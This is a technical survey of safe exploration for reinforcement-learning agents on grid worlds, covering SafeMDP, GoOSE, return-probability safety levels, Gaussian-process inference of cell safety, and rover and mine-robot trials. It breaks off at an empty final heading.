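# Safe exploration in grid worlds where the safety of some cells is unknown

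## Crossing a grid when some cells may be unsafe

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about unfamiliar surroundings without doing serious harm. It arises for robots, industrial controllers and any other agent that has to act before it knows what all of its actions do. Researchers often study it in grid worlds, which are maps divided into cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) uses such maps to test learning agents because they keep the learning problem simple and leave few other explanations when an agent misbehaves. The paper also proposes them as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a grid of at most ten by ten cells will probably be no safer in a world where testing is much harder.

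The cells in a grid world can represent real terrain. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) consider a rover that collects rock samples on Mars without knowing how valuable or safe each spot is. They test their method on artificial grids and on Martian terrain data. Much of such a rover's map consists of unknown cells, which the agent cannot yet classify as safe or unsafe to enter. An unknown cell might break or trap the rover, or the rover's wheels might damage the ground there. If the short route to the goal crosses unknown cells, the agent needs a rule for when it may enter one.

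### A grid with two routes

A grid of fifteen cells is enough to pose the problem.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Middle row | safe | wall | wall | wall | safe |
| Bottom row | start | unknown | safe | unknown | goal |

The robot starts at the bottom left and has to reach the goal at the bottom right. It can move up, down, left or right. If it tries to move into a wall or off the edge, it stays where it is. The run ends when the robot reaches the goal.

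The straight route takes four moves to the right and crosses the two unknown cells, in columns 2 and 4 of the bottom row. Each is safe with probability 0.95, independently of the other. The detour takes eight moves (two up, four right and two down), all over cells the robot knows are safe. Because of the walls, the robot cannot switch routes halfway without going back to one end. The robot also knows that the cell in column 3 of the bottom row is safe, but it can only get there by crossing an unknown cell.

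The layout doesn't specify why an unsafe cell is bad. The cell could wreck the robot, trap it, or be ground that somebody wants left alone, and whether four moves are worth the risk depends a good deal on which of these it is.

### States, policies, occupancy and belief

Such a map is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the two-route grid, the twelve open cells are the states, the four directions are the actions, every move goes in the chosen direction with probability 1, and a reward of −1 per move would favour the shorter route. Moves can also be uncertain. *C-MCTS* (2023) describes an eight-by-eight grid in which wind along the top row pushes the agent down one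 square with probability 0.3, whichever action it chooses.

If the robot can ruin a cell by passing through it, the robot's position alone no longer satisfies the Markov condition, and the state must also record the cell's condition. With two cells that may each be intact or ruined, the number of states grows from twelve to up to forty-eight.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. "Go right in every cell of the bottom row" is a policy that produces the straight route. A policy may also involve chance, such as tossing a coin at the start to choose between right and up. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

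The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, usually with later steps discounted. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot can pass through both unknown cells, the straight route has an occupancy of 1 for moving right from the start, then 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the next three cells, and 0 everywhere on the top row. The total occupancy for leaving a cell must equal the discounted total for arriving there, plus 1 if the cell is the start.

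The occupancy measure is useful because it turns questions about routes into sums. Expected reward, for example, is the sum of each occupancy times its reward. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, forbid a state by setting its occupancy to zero, and they note that where moves involve chance, one could instead put an upper limit on the occupancy of unsafe states. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that dividing the occupancy of each action by the total for its state gives back the policy. The coin-tossing policy has an occupancy of 0.5 for "right" and 0.5 for "up" at the start, so the division gives each action a probability of 0.5.

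So far, the agent has known how its world works. When it knows only part of the world, it needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the unknown parts may be like. In the two-route grid, the belief covers four possible worlds: both unknown cells are safe (probability 0.9025), only column 2 is unsafe (0.0475), only column 4 is unsafe (0.0475), or both are unsafe (0.0025). Once the robot has crossed column 2 unharmed, it can rule out the two worlds where that cell is unsafe, but the probability that column 4 is unsafe is still 0.05, because the two cells are independent. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) models uncertainty about a robot's surroundings in this way, and also allows beliefs in which the unknowns are correlated, so that observing one cell gives the agent information about others. The paper argues that safe exploration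 usually depends on such correlations, since the agent has to learn about a cell before entering it.

### Why trial and error fails

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, define reinforcement learning as the problem of an agent that learns "through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment". The trials include actions that do not look best at the moment but may teach the agent something. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, mention two common exploration methods. Epsilon-greedy exploration occasionally takes a random action, while R-max rates anything the agent has not yet tried as excellent until experience corrects the rating. Over enough runs of the two-route grid, an epsilon-greedy agent will enter column 2 by chance, whereas an R-max agent will head there because it rates the unknown cells highest.

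A mistake made during trial and error loses an agent a few points in a video game. Outside a game, it can destroy the agent or leave it in a trap, a state from which it cannot get back to where it was. Moldovan and Abbeel built grid worlds with many traps by giving every cell a height from 1 to 5 and letting the agent drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. A deep pit with steep sides is then easy to enter and impossible to leave. When they ran an ordinary exploration algorithm on a simulated stretch of Mars, the agent quickly got stuck in a crater. A wrecked robot also cannot return to its earlier state, so formal models often treat damage and entrapment alike.

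Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses "trap" more narrowly, for a state that, once reached, makes the agent lose reward at a steady rate forever. A one-way drop into an area with good rewards is a trap under the first definition but not under Kosoy's.

Kosoy also gives a short example of why cleverness alone cannot solve the problem. There are two actions, *a* and *b*. In one world, *a* earns a reward of 1 each time, while a single use of *b* sends the agent permanently to a state where the reward is always 0. The other world is the same with *a* and *b* exchanged. The agent does not know which world it is in, so its first choice is a guess. If it picks *a* with probability *p*, it gets stuck in the zero-reward state with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second, and one of those is at least one half. So in at least one of the worlds it loses, on average,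 at least half of what it could have earned, however long it runs. Its regret, which is the gap between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earns, therefore grows in proportion to time in that world.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents an example of the same kind from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter and concludes that the general problem is not learnable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls its example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The problem requires only one irreversible step that looks the same as a harmless one, so it can arise even in a small world with no hostile opponent.

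Many theorems still guarantee low regret, but most rely on assumptions or measures of success that avoid the problem in this example. Some assume that the world has no traps. Others return the agent to the start after each episode, so that a fatal mistake ruins only one episode. Kosoy remarks that algorithms built for these conditions, if they are general enough, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Still others score the agent only on how well it does from its current position. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent in Hell succeeds by this measure, since none of its available actions is better than any other. These approaches are reasonable when the agent trains in a simulator that resembles the real world closely enough. They are of little use to the owner of a single rover or a car, since, as Plaut and colleagues say of the car, driving superbly after a crash cannot make up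 for it.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves this point for agents that are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are. Under a mild assumption about the world, an agent with the strong form of this guarantee must keep trying everything, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible to bring about. For example, the agent will either enter a fatal cell or end up somewhere from which it can no longer reach that cell. A better learning algorithm cannot avoid this by exploring just enough and then stopping, unless it gives up the guarantee.

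The agent lacks knowledge from any source other than its own mistakes. A little such knowledge is often enough to explore safely. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. That person needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

### Three things the agent may not know

"Is this cell safe?" can mean at least three things. Suppose a lawn-mowing robot comes to a patch of bare earth. It may not know whether the earth is deep mud, where its wheels would sink and leave it stuck. It may know that the ground is firm, but not whether its wheels will leave ruts. Or it may know that they will leave ruts, but not whether the owner, who may have sown the patch yesterday, would mind.

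The agent may not know whether entering a cell will harm the agent, what entering will do to the cell, or whether a person minds that change. These unknowns are worth separating because different evidence settles each one. A slope sensor or a cautious look from the next cell gives evidence about the danger to the robot. Learning about ruts requires knowing how wheels and soil behave, or looking back at a similar patch after crossing it. Examining the soil cannot show what the owner wants.

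Research papers tend to study one kind of uncertainty and assume the others away, which can make their results look more comparable than they are. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) assume that the agent knows where each move leads but not the safety value of each cell. The agent must visit only cells whose value is above a threshold, and its visits do not change the values. Murali and colleagues use the same set-up ten years later. In Moldovan and Abbeel's work, the agent does not know which moves will succeed, so it does not know whether it can get back out of a place it enters.

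In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent knows everything about how the world works, including which carpets its route would dirty. It does not know which of those changes its user would accept, and in this model it can find out only by asking.

Leike and colleagues made a similar distinction in their test grids. In one, a robot that is not waterproof must cross an island without touching the water, which they class as a problem of safe exploration. In another, the agent can reach its goal sooner by pushing a box into a corner, where it can never retrieve it. They class this as a side effect, a change the agent makes to the world while pursuing its goal that is not part of the goal. The agent's reward does not depend on where the box ends up, so an agent could learn exactly how boxes move and earn the maximum reward without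 any sign that somebody wanted the box to stay movable.

All three kinds of ignorance can also apply to the same cell. For example, the mower's wheels may churn firm ground into mud on the way in, making the cell dangerous for the mower on the way back.

### Five answers

Researchers have proposed five main rules for when an agent may enter a cell whose safety is unknown. Turchetta and colleagues let it enter when measurements from neighbouring cells show that the cell is safe. Moldovan and Abbeel let it enter if it is likely enough to find a way back. In work on constrained MDPs, the agent maximises expected reward and may enter as long as expected harm stays below a limit. Another approach adds a shield, a component that blocks actions it rates as too risky, and lets the agent make any move the shield permits. Zhang and colleagues have the agent wait until a person has allowed the change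 that crossing the cell would cause.

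## Inferring a cell's safety from its neighbours

Turchetta and colleagues let a robot enter an unknown cell only if nearby measurements indicate that the cell is safe. This rule is easiest to defend for a lone rover on Mars, because nobody can repair the rover and one bad entry may end the mission, while exploring slowly only takes longer. The rule applies from the first move, when the rover has the least information, and it forbids a risky entry no matter how many other cells the rover has entered safely.

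A rover that enters only cells it has inferred to be safe can often still explore real ground, because many hazards have signs that can be measured from the next cell. The ground usually steepens before the wall of a crater, and radiation rises near its source. A robot that measures these things can infer that a few nearby cells are safe, enter them, and repeat the process from there. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it will eventually explore every cell that this kind of inference can show to be safe, and will very probably never enter an unsafe one.

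This inference depends on neighbouring cells being alike. In the two-route grid they aren't, so the robot can't infer anything about column 2 from what it measures at the start, and a robot that follows this rule takes the detour. To do better, it needs a measurable quantity and a reason to think that the quantity changes gradually from cell to cell.

### Continuity and Gaussian processes

Suppose every cell *s* has a safety value *r*(*s*) and is safe if that value is at least a threshold *h*. For a rover, the value might describe the slope. The robot can measure the value where it stands, with some error.

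A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit to how steeply it can change. The limit is the Lipschitz constant *L*. For any two cells *s* and *s*′ at a distance *d*(*s*, *s*′) from each other,

|*r*(*s*) − *r*(*s*′)| ≤ *L* · *d*(*s*, *s*′).

Suppose a robot's cell has a known value of at least 0.9, *L* is 0.3 per cell, and the threshold is 0.5. The value one step away is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the robot may go there. Two steps away, the value could be as low as 0.3, so the robot may not go there yet, even though the cell may be safe. It first moves to the nearer cell and measures again. If this establishes a lower bound of 0.8 there, the farther cell's lower bound is 0.5, which meets the threshold, but with a bound of only 0.7 the robot has to stay out.

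Because measurements contain errors, SafeMDP, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, uses a Gaussian process to compute the lower bound of 0.9. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and here each function assigns a safety value to every cell on the map. The process is defined by an average value for each cell before any measurement, usually set to 0, and a kernel, which is a formula for how strongly the values of any two cells vary together. The values at any group of cells then follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so a measurement at one cell changes the estimates for the others by an exact formula.

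A common kernel is exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where *d* is the distance between two cells and ℓ is the lengthscale, which sets how far the correlation extends. With a lengthscale of two cells, the correlation is 0.88 between adjacent cells, 0.61 at two steps and 0.04 at five. If the robot starts with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere and makes one error-free measurement, the standard deviation drops to 0 at that cell, 0.47 at adjacent cells and 0.80 two steps away, but barely changes five steps away.

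Let **y** be the list of noisy measurements, **K** the table of covariances between the measured cells, **k** the list of covariances between those cells and the cell *s*, and σ² the variance of the measurement error. The estimate for *s* is then **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**y**, and its variance is *k*(*s*, *s*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k**. SafeMDP's confidence interval for each cell extends √β standard deviations below and above the estimate, so a larger β makes the robot more cautious.

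### How SafeMDP explores

SafeMDP starts from a small set of cells that somebody already knows to be safe and repeats the following steps.

1. It computes a new confidence interval for every cell and keeps only the part that overlaps with the cell's earlier intervals. The lower bound *l*(*s*) can therefore never fall, and the upper bound *u*(*s*) can never rise.
2. It clears a cell *s* if some cell *s*′ in the current safe set satisfies *l*(*s*′) − *L* · *d*(*s*, *s*′) ≥ *h*. This is the 0.9 − 0.3 calculation from above.
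3. From the cleared cells, it admits to the safe set only those that the robot can enter in one move from the old safe set and from which it can return there through cleared cells alone.
4. It looks within the safe set for "expanders", cells where a favourable measurement could clear something new. A cell *s* is an expander if *u*(*s*) − *L* · *d*(*s*, *s*′) ≥ *h* for some cell *s*′ that step 2 has not cleared.
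5. It chooses the expander with the widest confidence interval, sends the robot there by the shortest path through safe cells, takes a measurement and goes back to step 1.

The algorithm stops when there are no expanders left, or when the widest interval among them is no wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

The entry condition in step 3 excludes safe cells that can be reached only through unknown ones, such as column 3 in the bottom row of the two-route grid. The return condition keeps the robot out of traps such as steep-sided pits, even if the pit floor itself is harmless. Every cell on the path back must have passed the safety test, which is stricter than requiring only that the robot be likely to return.

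By measuring only expanders, the robot avoids measurements that could not show a neighbour to be safe. With the numbers used above, a safe cell with an interval from 0.6 to 0.9 cannot yet show that its neighbour is safe, because 0.6 − 0.3 is too low. It is still worth measuring again, because its true value might be near 0.9. A cell with an interval from 0.55 to 0.7 is not worth measuring again, because even a true value of 0.7 would guarantee only 0.4 for the neighbour, which is too low.

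### What the theorem guarantees

Besides known moves and fixed safety values, the main theorem of Turchetta and colleagues assumes that every move has its intended result and that the robot knows a valid Lipschitz constant for the safety values. These values must also be smooth by the standards of the chosen kernel, meaning that their norm in the kernel's "reproducing kernel Hilbert space", a measure of how much a function wiggles, must not exceed a known bound *B*. Measurement errors must average zero and stay within a fixed range. The starting cells must be safe, and the robot must be able to travel between any two of them without leaving the set.

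The user picks an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the algorithm sets

β = 2*B* + 300γ log³(*t*/δ)

after *t* measurements, where γ is the most information that *t* measurements could give about the safety values. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every cell the robot ever visits is safe. With the same probability, the safe set comes to include, after a finite number of measurements, every cell that a robot could clear from the starting cells if it knew the values to within ε. The number of measurements that the theorem allows for this grows with the size of the region and with 1/ε².

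The δ covers the whole run, so this guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the risk of each step. A robot with an independent 1% risk of failure at each of 500 steps would have a 99% chance of failing at least once.

The guarantee of full exploration covers only cells that continuity can show to be safe. Suppose every cell on a wide plain has a true value of 0.7, with the same threshold of 0.5 and the same *L* of 0.3 per cell. The whole plain is safe, but the robot can never infer a cell's safety from its neighbour, because the lowest value it can rule in is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is below the threshold. Halving the cell width reduces *L* to 0.15 per cell and raises that lower bound to 0.55, which is enough, but the robot then has about four times as many cells to deal with.

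### The Mars test

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation built on real Martian terrain data, covering 120 by 70 metres in one-metre cells. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the safety limit at 25° to leave a margin. They defined safety for moves rather than cells, because a slope that is too steep to climb may be safe to descend. The algorithm needed no change, since one can treat each move as an extra state between two cells. The rover measured heights, and the Gaussian process over heights gave the slope estimates.

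The rover started on fairly flat ground near the top of the map. One corner had a hill that it could not climb, and another had a crater that it could not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted its first unsafe move. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and went around the crater.

The experiment also included four comparison methods. A rover without the return condition soon reached a spot from which it had no safe path to its next target. One that ignored the slope limit treated every cell as reachable, crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. A rover that kept both safety conditions but did not look for expanders stayed safe, but it covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations. The comparison is good evidence that a robot needs both the slope limit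 and the return condition, though it covers only one patch of ground.

The rover test is much weaker evidence for the theorem, because it didn't use quite the same algorithm as the proof. It used the Gaussian process's intervals directly to decide which moves were safe, and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. It also fixed β at 2, which puts the bounds about 1.4 standard deviations from the estimate. With δ at 0.05 and 100 measurements, the theorem requires a β above 130,000 even if γ is only 1, which puts the bounds about 360 standard deviations from the estimate. A rover with bounds that wide would hardly ever classify a new cell as safe. The paper acknowledges the change and describes it as aiming for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. Getting both safety and useful exploration also required tuning the kernel. The test therefore supports a sensible,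 well-tuned approximation of SafeMDP, but the guarantee over a whole run depends on the proof alone.

### Exploring towards a goal

SafeMDP is designed to learn the whole safe region, which is wasteful if the robot only needs to reach a goal. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) addressed this in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* with GoOSE ("Goal Oriented Safe Exploration"), an algorithm that can be added to any planner that ignores safety.

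GoOSE keeps two sets of cells. The pessimistic set uses the lower confidence bounds and contains the cells that the robot may enter now. The optimistic set uses the upper bounds and contains every cell that could still be safe. The planner proposes a target from the optimistic set. If the target is also in the pessimistic set, the robot goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements at safe cells that could help show that the robot can reach the target safely. It continues until the target joins the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic set. If the target drops out, the planner proposes another.

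GoOSE also applies the clearing step repeatedly before it takes the next measurement. In a corridor of *m* cells where the bound at each cell is enough to clear the next, SafeMDP clears the corridor in *m* − 1 rounds and GoOSE in one. The safety guarantee holds for any rule GoOSE uses to rank possible measurements. If the rule ranks them all equally, GoOSE behaves like SafeMDP.

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP on 800 artificial grids, with sides of 20 to 90 cells, and on 64 trips across maps from 16 places on Mars. On the artificial grids, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP to find a first path to the goal. On the Mars maps, it needed 30% as many, and its travel cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's. SEO, a 2018 method by Wachi and colleagues, had a travel cost of only 0.7% of SafeMDP's, but it took over five times as long to compute as SafeMDP and is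 not guaranteed to find a path when one exists. Turchetta and colleagues again replaced the theorem's confidence factor with a fixed value, this time 3. They also did not use the Lipschitz constant to decide which cells were safe, because it is hard to estimate for an unknown function.

### Continuity without probabilities

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) also assumes continuity, but doesn't use a Gaussian process. The paper considers a robot that doesn't know where its moves lead. A state counts as safe if the robot can certainly return from it to its starting set of states. The continuity assumption applies to the moves, so the same action taken from two nearby states must lead to nearby states.

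In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm near the middle and gets muddier towards both ends, until the robot can't move at all. The Lipschitz constant is 3, so the same jump from two spots 0.2 apart must end at points no more than 0.6 apart. If a jump from position 0 landed at 1, the same jump from 0.2 must land between 0.4 and 1.6. Every other recorded jump gives another range, and the true landing point lies where all the ranges overlap. The robot makes a jump only if every position in the overlap is safe.

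If the constants are large enough and the same move from the same state always has the same result, the robot is certain never to enter an unsafe state. This guarantee no longer holds if the constants are underestimated. Overestimating them is safe but slows the robot down.

In a simulation with mud, a robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions, while Bıyık and colleagues' method stayed safe and expanded its safe set faster than the other safe methods. In a second simulation, with hills instead of mud, random jumping was harmless because the jumps were short and the slopes pushed the robot back towards the middle. None of the methods found the whole safe region there within 600 actions. One comparison method always made the jump expected to enlarge the safe set most, and it stayed near one edge from about its 220th action until the run ended at 2,000. Bıyık and colleagues had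 more success choosing the jump that would most reduce uncertainty about all moves. Their method needs more computing than one based on Gaussian processes, and both test worlds have only one dimension.

### Trials with a robot in a mine

In *Planning under uncertainty for safe robot exploration using Gaussian process prediction*, Stephens, Budd and colleagues (2024) largely moved the approach out of simulation, with a robot that has to avoid high radiation. The planner uses the Gaussian process to calculate the probability of reaching a place safely and the probability of returning safely to visited ground. It accepts a destination only if both are at least 0.99. Unlike SafeMDP, it can pick destinations several moves away and weigh what it would learn there against the length of the trip.

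Neither the new planner nor SafeMDP broke the radiation limit in simulated versions of a reactor room and a section of the mine at Corsham in England, with 400 runs for each method. They explored about equally well, but the new planner travelled much less. On one map where most of the area was safe, it travelled about a fifth as far as SafeMDP.

In some layouts, caution limited how much the robot explored. When it started right beside an unsafe area, it explored almost nothing. In another layout, it had to approach a more dangerous spot before it could turn a corner. Most runs there covered close to 80% of the safe area, but in some the robot got a few high readings by chance, classified the turn as unsafe, and stopped with less than 10% explored.

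A second version of the planner, which builds its map as it goes, ran on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in the real mine. The radiation was still simulated, for health and safety reasons. In three runs, Spot explored 348, 322 and 345 square metres of about 400 that were safely accessible, and never exceeded the limit. In the run described in detail, Spot began to plan only one waypoint ahead as the readings rose, and stopped when the model rated everything in front of it as unsafe. Three runs with one radiation layout show that the method can work on a real robot, but give little idea of how often it would fail.

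The simulations for this version show more clearly why the confidence bounds matter. A planner that used only the Gaussian process's best estimate and ignored its uncertainty frequently ended up in unsafe places. Another test used a simple rule with no model, in which the robot turns back once radiation reaches a set fraction of the limit. At 30% of the limit, the robot stayed safe in almost every run but often explored less. At 80%, it explored more and broke the limit far more often.

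### When moves go astray

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that every move ends where the robot intended, but a rover on sand may slide into the next cell instead. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to handle such slips. On a grid, the robot attempts a move only if every cell where it might end up is safe. From each of those cells, it must also be able to return to the safe set without risking an unsafe cell, however often it slips.

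They tested it on eight maps with hazards such as craters and quicksand. The robot slipped more often than not, reaching the intended cell with probability 0.35 and otherwise landing on one of the two neighbouring diagonals. They compared it with a version of GoOSE that planned as though moves never went wrong, but could check the next intended cell and replan. They also tested a version for continuous space and another for a robot arm that must push past objects without tipping any of them too far.

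| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | GoOSE-based comparison | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous space, 425 runs per method | GoOSE-based comparison | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | The same, with bounds that relax when stuck | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | The same, with bounds that relax when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% |
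| Simulated arm, 55 trials | GoOSE-based comparison | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less randomness assumed | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more randomness assumed | 76.4% | 0% |

The comparison method's failures are only weak evidence against inference from neighbours, since the method made a false assumption about its own moves. They do show how quickly the protection disappears when one assumption fails. The absence of violations in 80 grid trials is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The other two versions don't guarantee a way back, so the robot can get stuck. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations in continuous space mainly to poor settings of the Gaussian process.

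The arm version was also tested on a real robot arm, which had to cross a table among Pringles cans that looked alike but had different weights inside. In both reported arrangements, the arm reached the other side without tipping a can too far. A controller that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over, but it had no safety method, so outperforming it is only weak evidence.

### Hazards with sharp edges

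Neighbouring cells can be a poor guide to a cell's safety because real hazards don't always build up gradually. A cliff can begin in the middle of level ground, and a buried mine may be undetectable from a metre away. Turchetta and colleagues concede this in principle, noting that nobody can guarantee safe exploration without prior knowledge of the safety values, for instance if those values are discontinuous.

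A cliff on a grid requires a very large Lipschitz constant. If the safety value falls from 0.9 to 0 between two adjacent cells, the constant must be at least 0.9 per cell. Because the constant applies to the whole map, a robot on a gentle plain far from the cliff must also allow for a drop of 0.9 at every step, so even a cell with a lower bound of 0.9 can't be used to show that its neighbours are safe. If the designer keeps the constant at 0.3 instead, the robot will be able to explore the plain but will eventually step off the cliff, having calculated that the next cell had a value of at least 0.6. Its measurements on the plain can't reveal the error because they fit both constants equally well.

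Stephens and colleagues measured the effect of wrong assumptions about smoothness. They varied the lengthscale of the Gaussian process, where a longer lengthscale assumes more smoothness, and made 400 simulated runs with each setting. At 1.5 metres, almost every run explored no more than 20% of the safe area. At 2 metres the robot covered more, and 0.5% of runs broke the radiation limit. At 2.5 metres it explored most reliably, but 3.25% of runs broke the limit, more than six times as many as at 2 metres. These failure rates are per run, so they aren't directly comparable with the required probability of 0.99, which applied to each choice of destination.

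Designers can often avoid sudden changes in the safety measure by modelling a different quantity. The Mars test modelled height because it changes more gradually at a crater's edge than a label of "inside" or "outside" the crater. Radiation near a strong source can vary by orders of magnitude, so Stephens and colleagues modelled its logarithm. When they used the raw level instead, the robot broke the limit significantly more often.

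Shinde and colleagues had a harder case with the robot arm, because a can doesn't tilt until the arm touches it. They added a term to the safety function that rises as the arm gets close to any object, so that the function would change more regularly. This makes the model easier to learn, but the added term depends only on distance, so it is the same for every can and doesn't show which ones are top-heavy. The arm still has to push gently to test for that, which works only because a can tilts a little before it falls.

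Some hazards give no warning in neighbouring cells. If the robot's sensors cannot detect a mine, the robot has no reading to extrapolate from, and a finer grid will not provide one. A newly sown patch of lawn may also give the same soil readings as the ground around it. A robot that needs evidence from neighbouring cells before it enters a cell can only go around these hazards, if a route exists, while one that assumes safety changes smoothly between cells will drive across them.

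## Exploring only where a way back is likely

In the two-route grid, a rule based on neighbouring cells sends the robot the long way round, even though each unknown cell is 95% likely to be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel use such probabilities to let an agent enter unfamiliar ground as long as it will probably be able to get home. The probability of getting home accounts for both wrecks and traps, since either would prevent the agent from returning.

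People often learn risky skills this way. In Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a novice pilot keeps a model helicopter low enough that it would land safely if shut down, and a skier stays out of a valley that has no lift.

### Ergodicity

Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. If the agent has only a belief about its world, ergodicity requires that, for any two states, a single policy takes it from one to the other with probability 1 under that belief. Most exploration algorithms have efficiency proofs that assume ergodicity, but few physical systems are ergodic. A crashed helicopter, for instance, cannot take off again on its own.

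Plaut and colleagues use "communicating" for what Moldovan and Abbeel call ergodic. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives "ergodic" a stricter textbook definition, which requires that under every fixed policy, not just a well-chosen one, the agent ends up circulating in the same set of states wherever it started. Two rooms joined by an open door are ergodic for Moldovan and Abbeel because the agent can always walk through, but they fail the stricter test because an agent that follows the policy "stay where you are" never leaves the room it started in.

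Baumann and colleagues also show how averages can mislead when a mistake is final. Their delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. The route through a crowd takes ten steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The route around the crowd takes twenty steps. A single trip through the crowd earns about 89 points on average, against 80 for the longer route. But if the robot keeps taking the shorter route, it will almost surely be destroyed, and after 23 trips even its expected total is lower than on the longer route.

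### The safety level

A rule that demanded a certain return would forbid nearly everything, because there is almost always some small chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the system. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a safety level δ, such as 0.9. (In the work on SafeMDP, δ was the acceptable probability of failure. Here a higher δ means more caution.)

The agent leaves its home state *s*₀ under an outbound policy. At some random time somebody recalls it, and it switches to a return policy. Let *X* be the state it is in at that moment. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

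E[Pr(the agent reaches *s*₀ from *X* under the return policy)] ≥ δ.

E averages over the possible worlds in the agent's belief, the recall times and any chance events on the way out. At each step the agent is recalled with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so with γ = 0.99 it has about 100 steps on average before recall.

Suppose that the unsafe cells in the two-route grid are traps, that γ is 0.9, and that the robot waits at the goal after reaching it. Under the policy "go right", there is a 0.1 probability that the recall comes before the robot moves, in which case it is already home. There is a 0.171 probability that the recall comes after the robot enters column 2 but before it enters column 4, and the chance of return is then 0.95. In the remaining cases, which have probability 0.729, the robot must survive both unknown cells, so the chance of return is 0.9025. The average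 is about 0.92, so the straight route is safe at level 0.9 but not at 0.95.

Averaging over recall times gives little weight to distant dangers. With the same γ, a policy that moves safely for 49 steps and then jumps into a pit still has a 99.5% chance of return, since the recall will probably come before the jump. An agent that followed such a policy to the end would jump into the pit. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent makes a new plan after every step, so it would normally reject the jump as it got closer to the pit.

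### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel considered three definitions that look more natural than theirs, and found a small MDP in which each goes wrong.

Labelling individual cells or moves as safe fails because safety can depend on what the agent does next and how often. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, two policies start with the same move and pass through the same state. One then alternates between two actions and is safe at level 0.8. The other repeats a different action and, with probability 1, ends up in a state it can never leave. The safety of the shared state therefore depends on the policy. Similarly, if each crossing of an icy ledge carries a 10% risk of a fall, the agent has a 90% chance of getting home after one crossing but a 35% chance after ten. SafeMDP can use a set of safe cells because it assumes that moves never go wrong and that visits do not change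 a cell's safety.

An agent may also fail to return even when a way back exists in every possible world, because it may not know which way to take. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and the agent can go from its start to a state B. In one world the way back leads through U, and in the other through L. An agent at B would have to guess which, and if a wrong turn is final, it gets home only half the time. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition excludes this case because the agent must first choose one return policy, and the definition then averages that policy's chance of success over the worlds.

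Merging the possible worlds into one average model also hides danger. For example, the only way home might be through a gate that is equally likely to be permanently locked or permanently unlocked. The true chance of return is 0.5. In the average model, however, each push opens the gate with probability 0.5, so five pushes would open it with probability 0.97, and an agent that keeps pushing is sure to get home. The model treats the pushes as independent, although the gate was already locked or unlocked before the agent arrived. This error affected the Mars simulation described below, where a rover that applied a safety level of 0.98 to the average model explored as poorly as one with no safety constraint.

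### Why the exact test is hard

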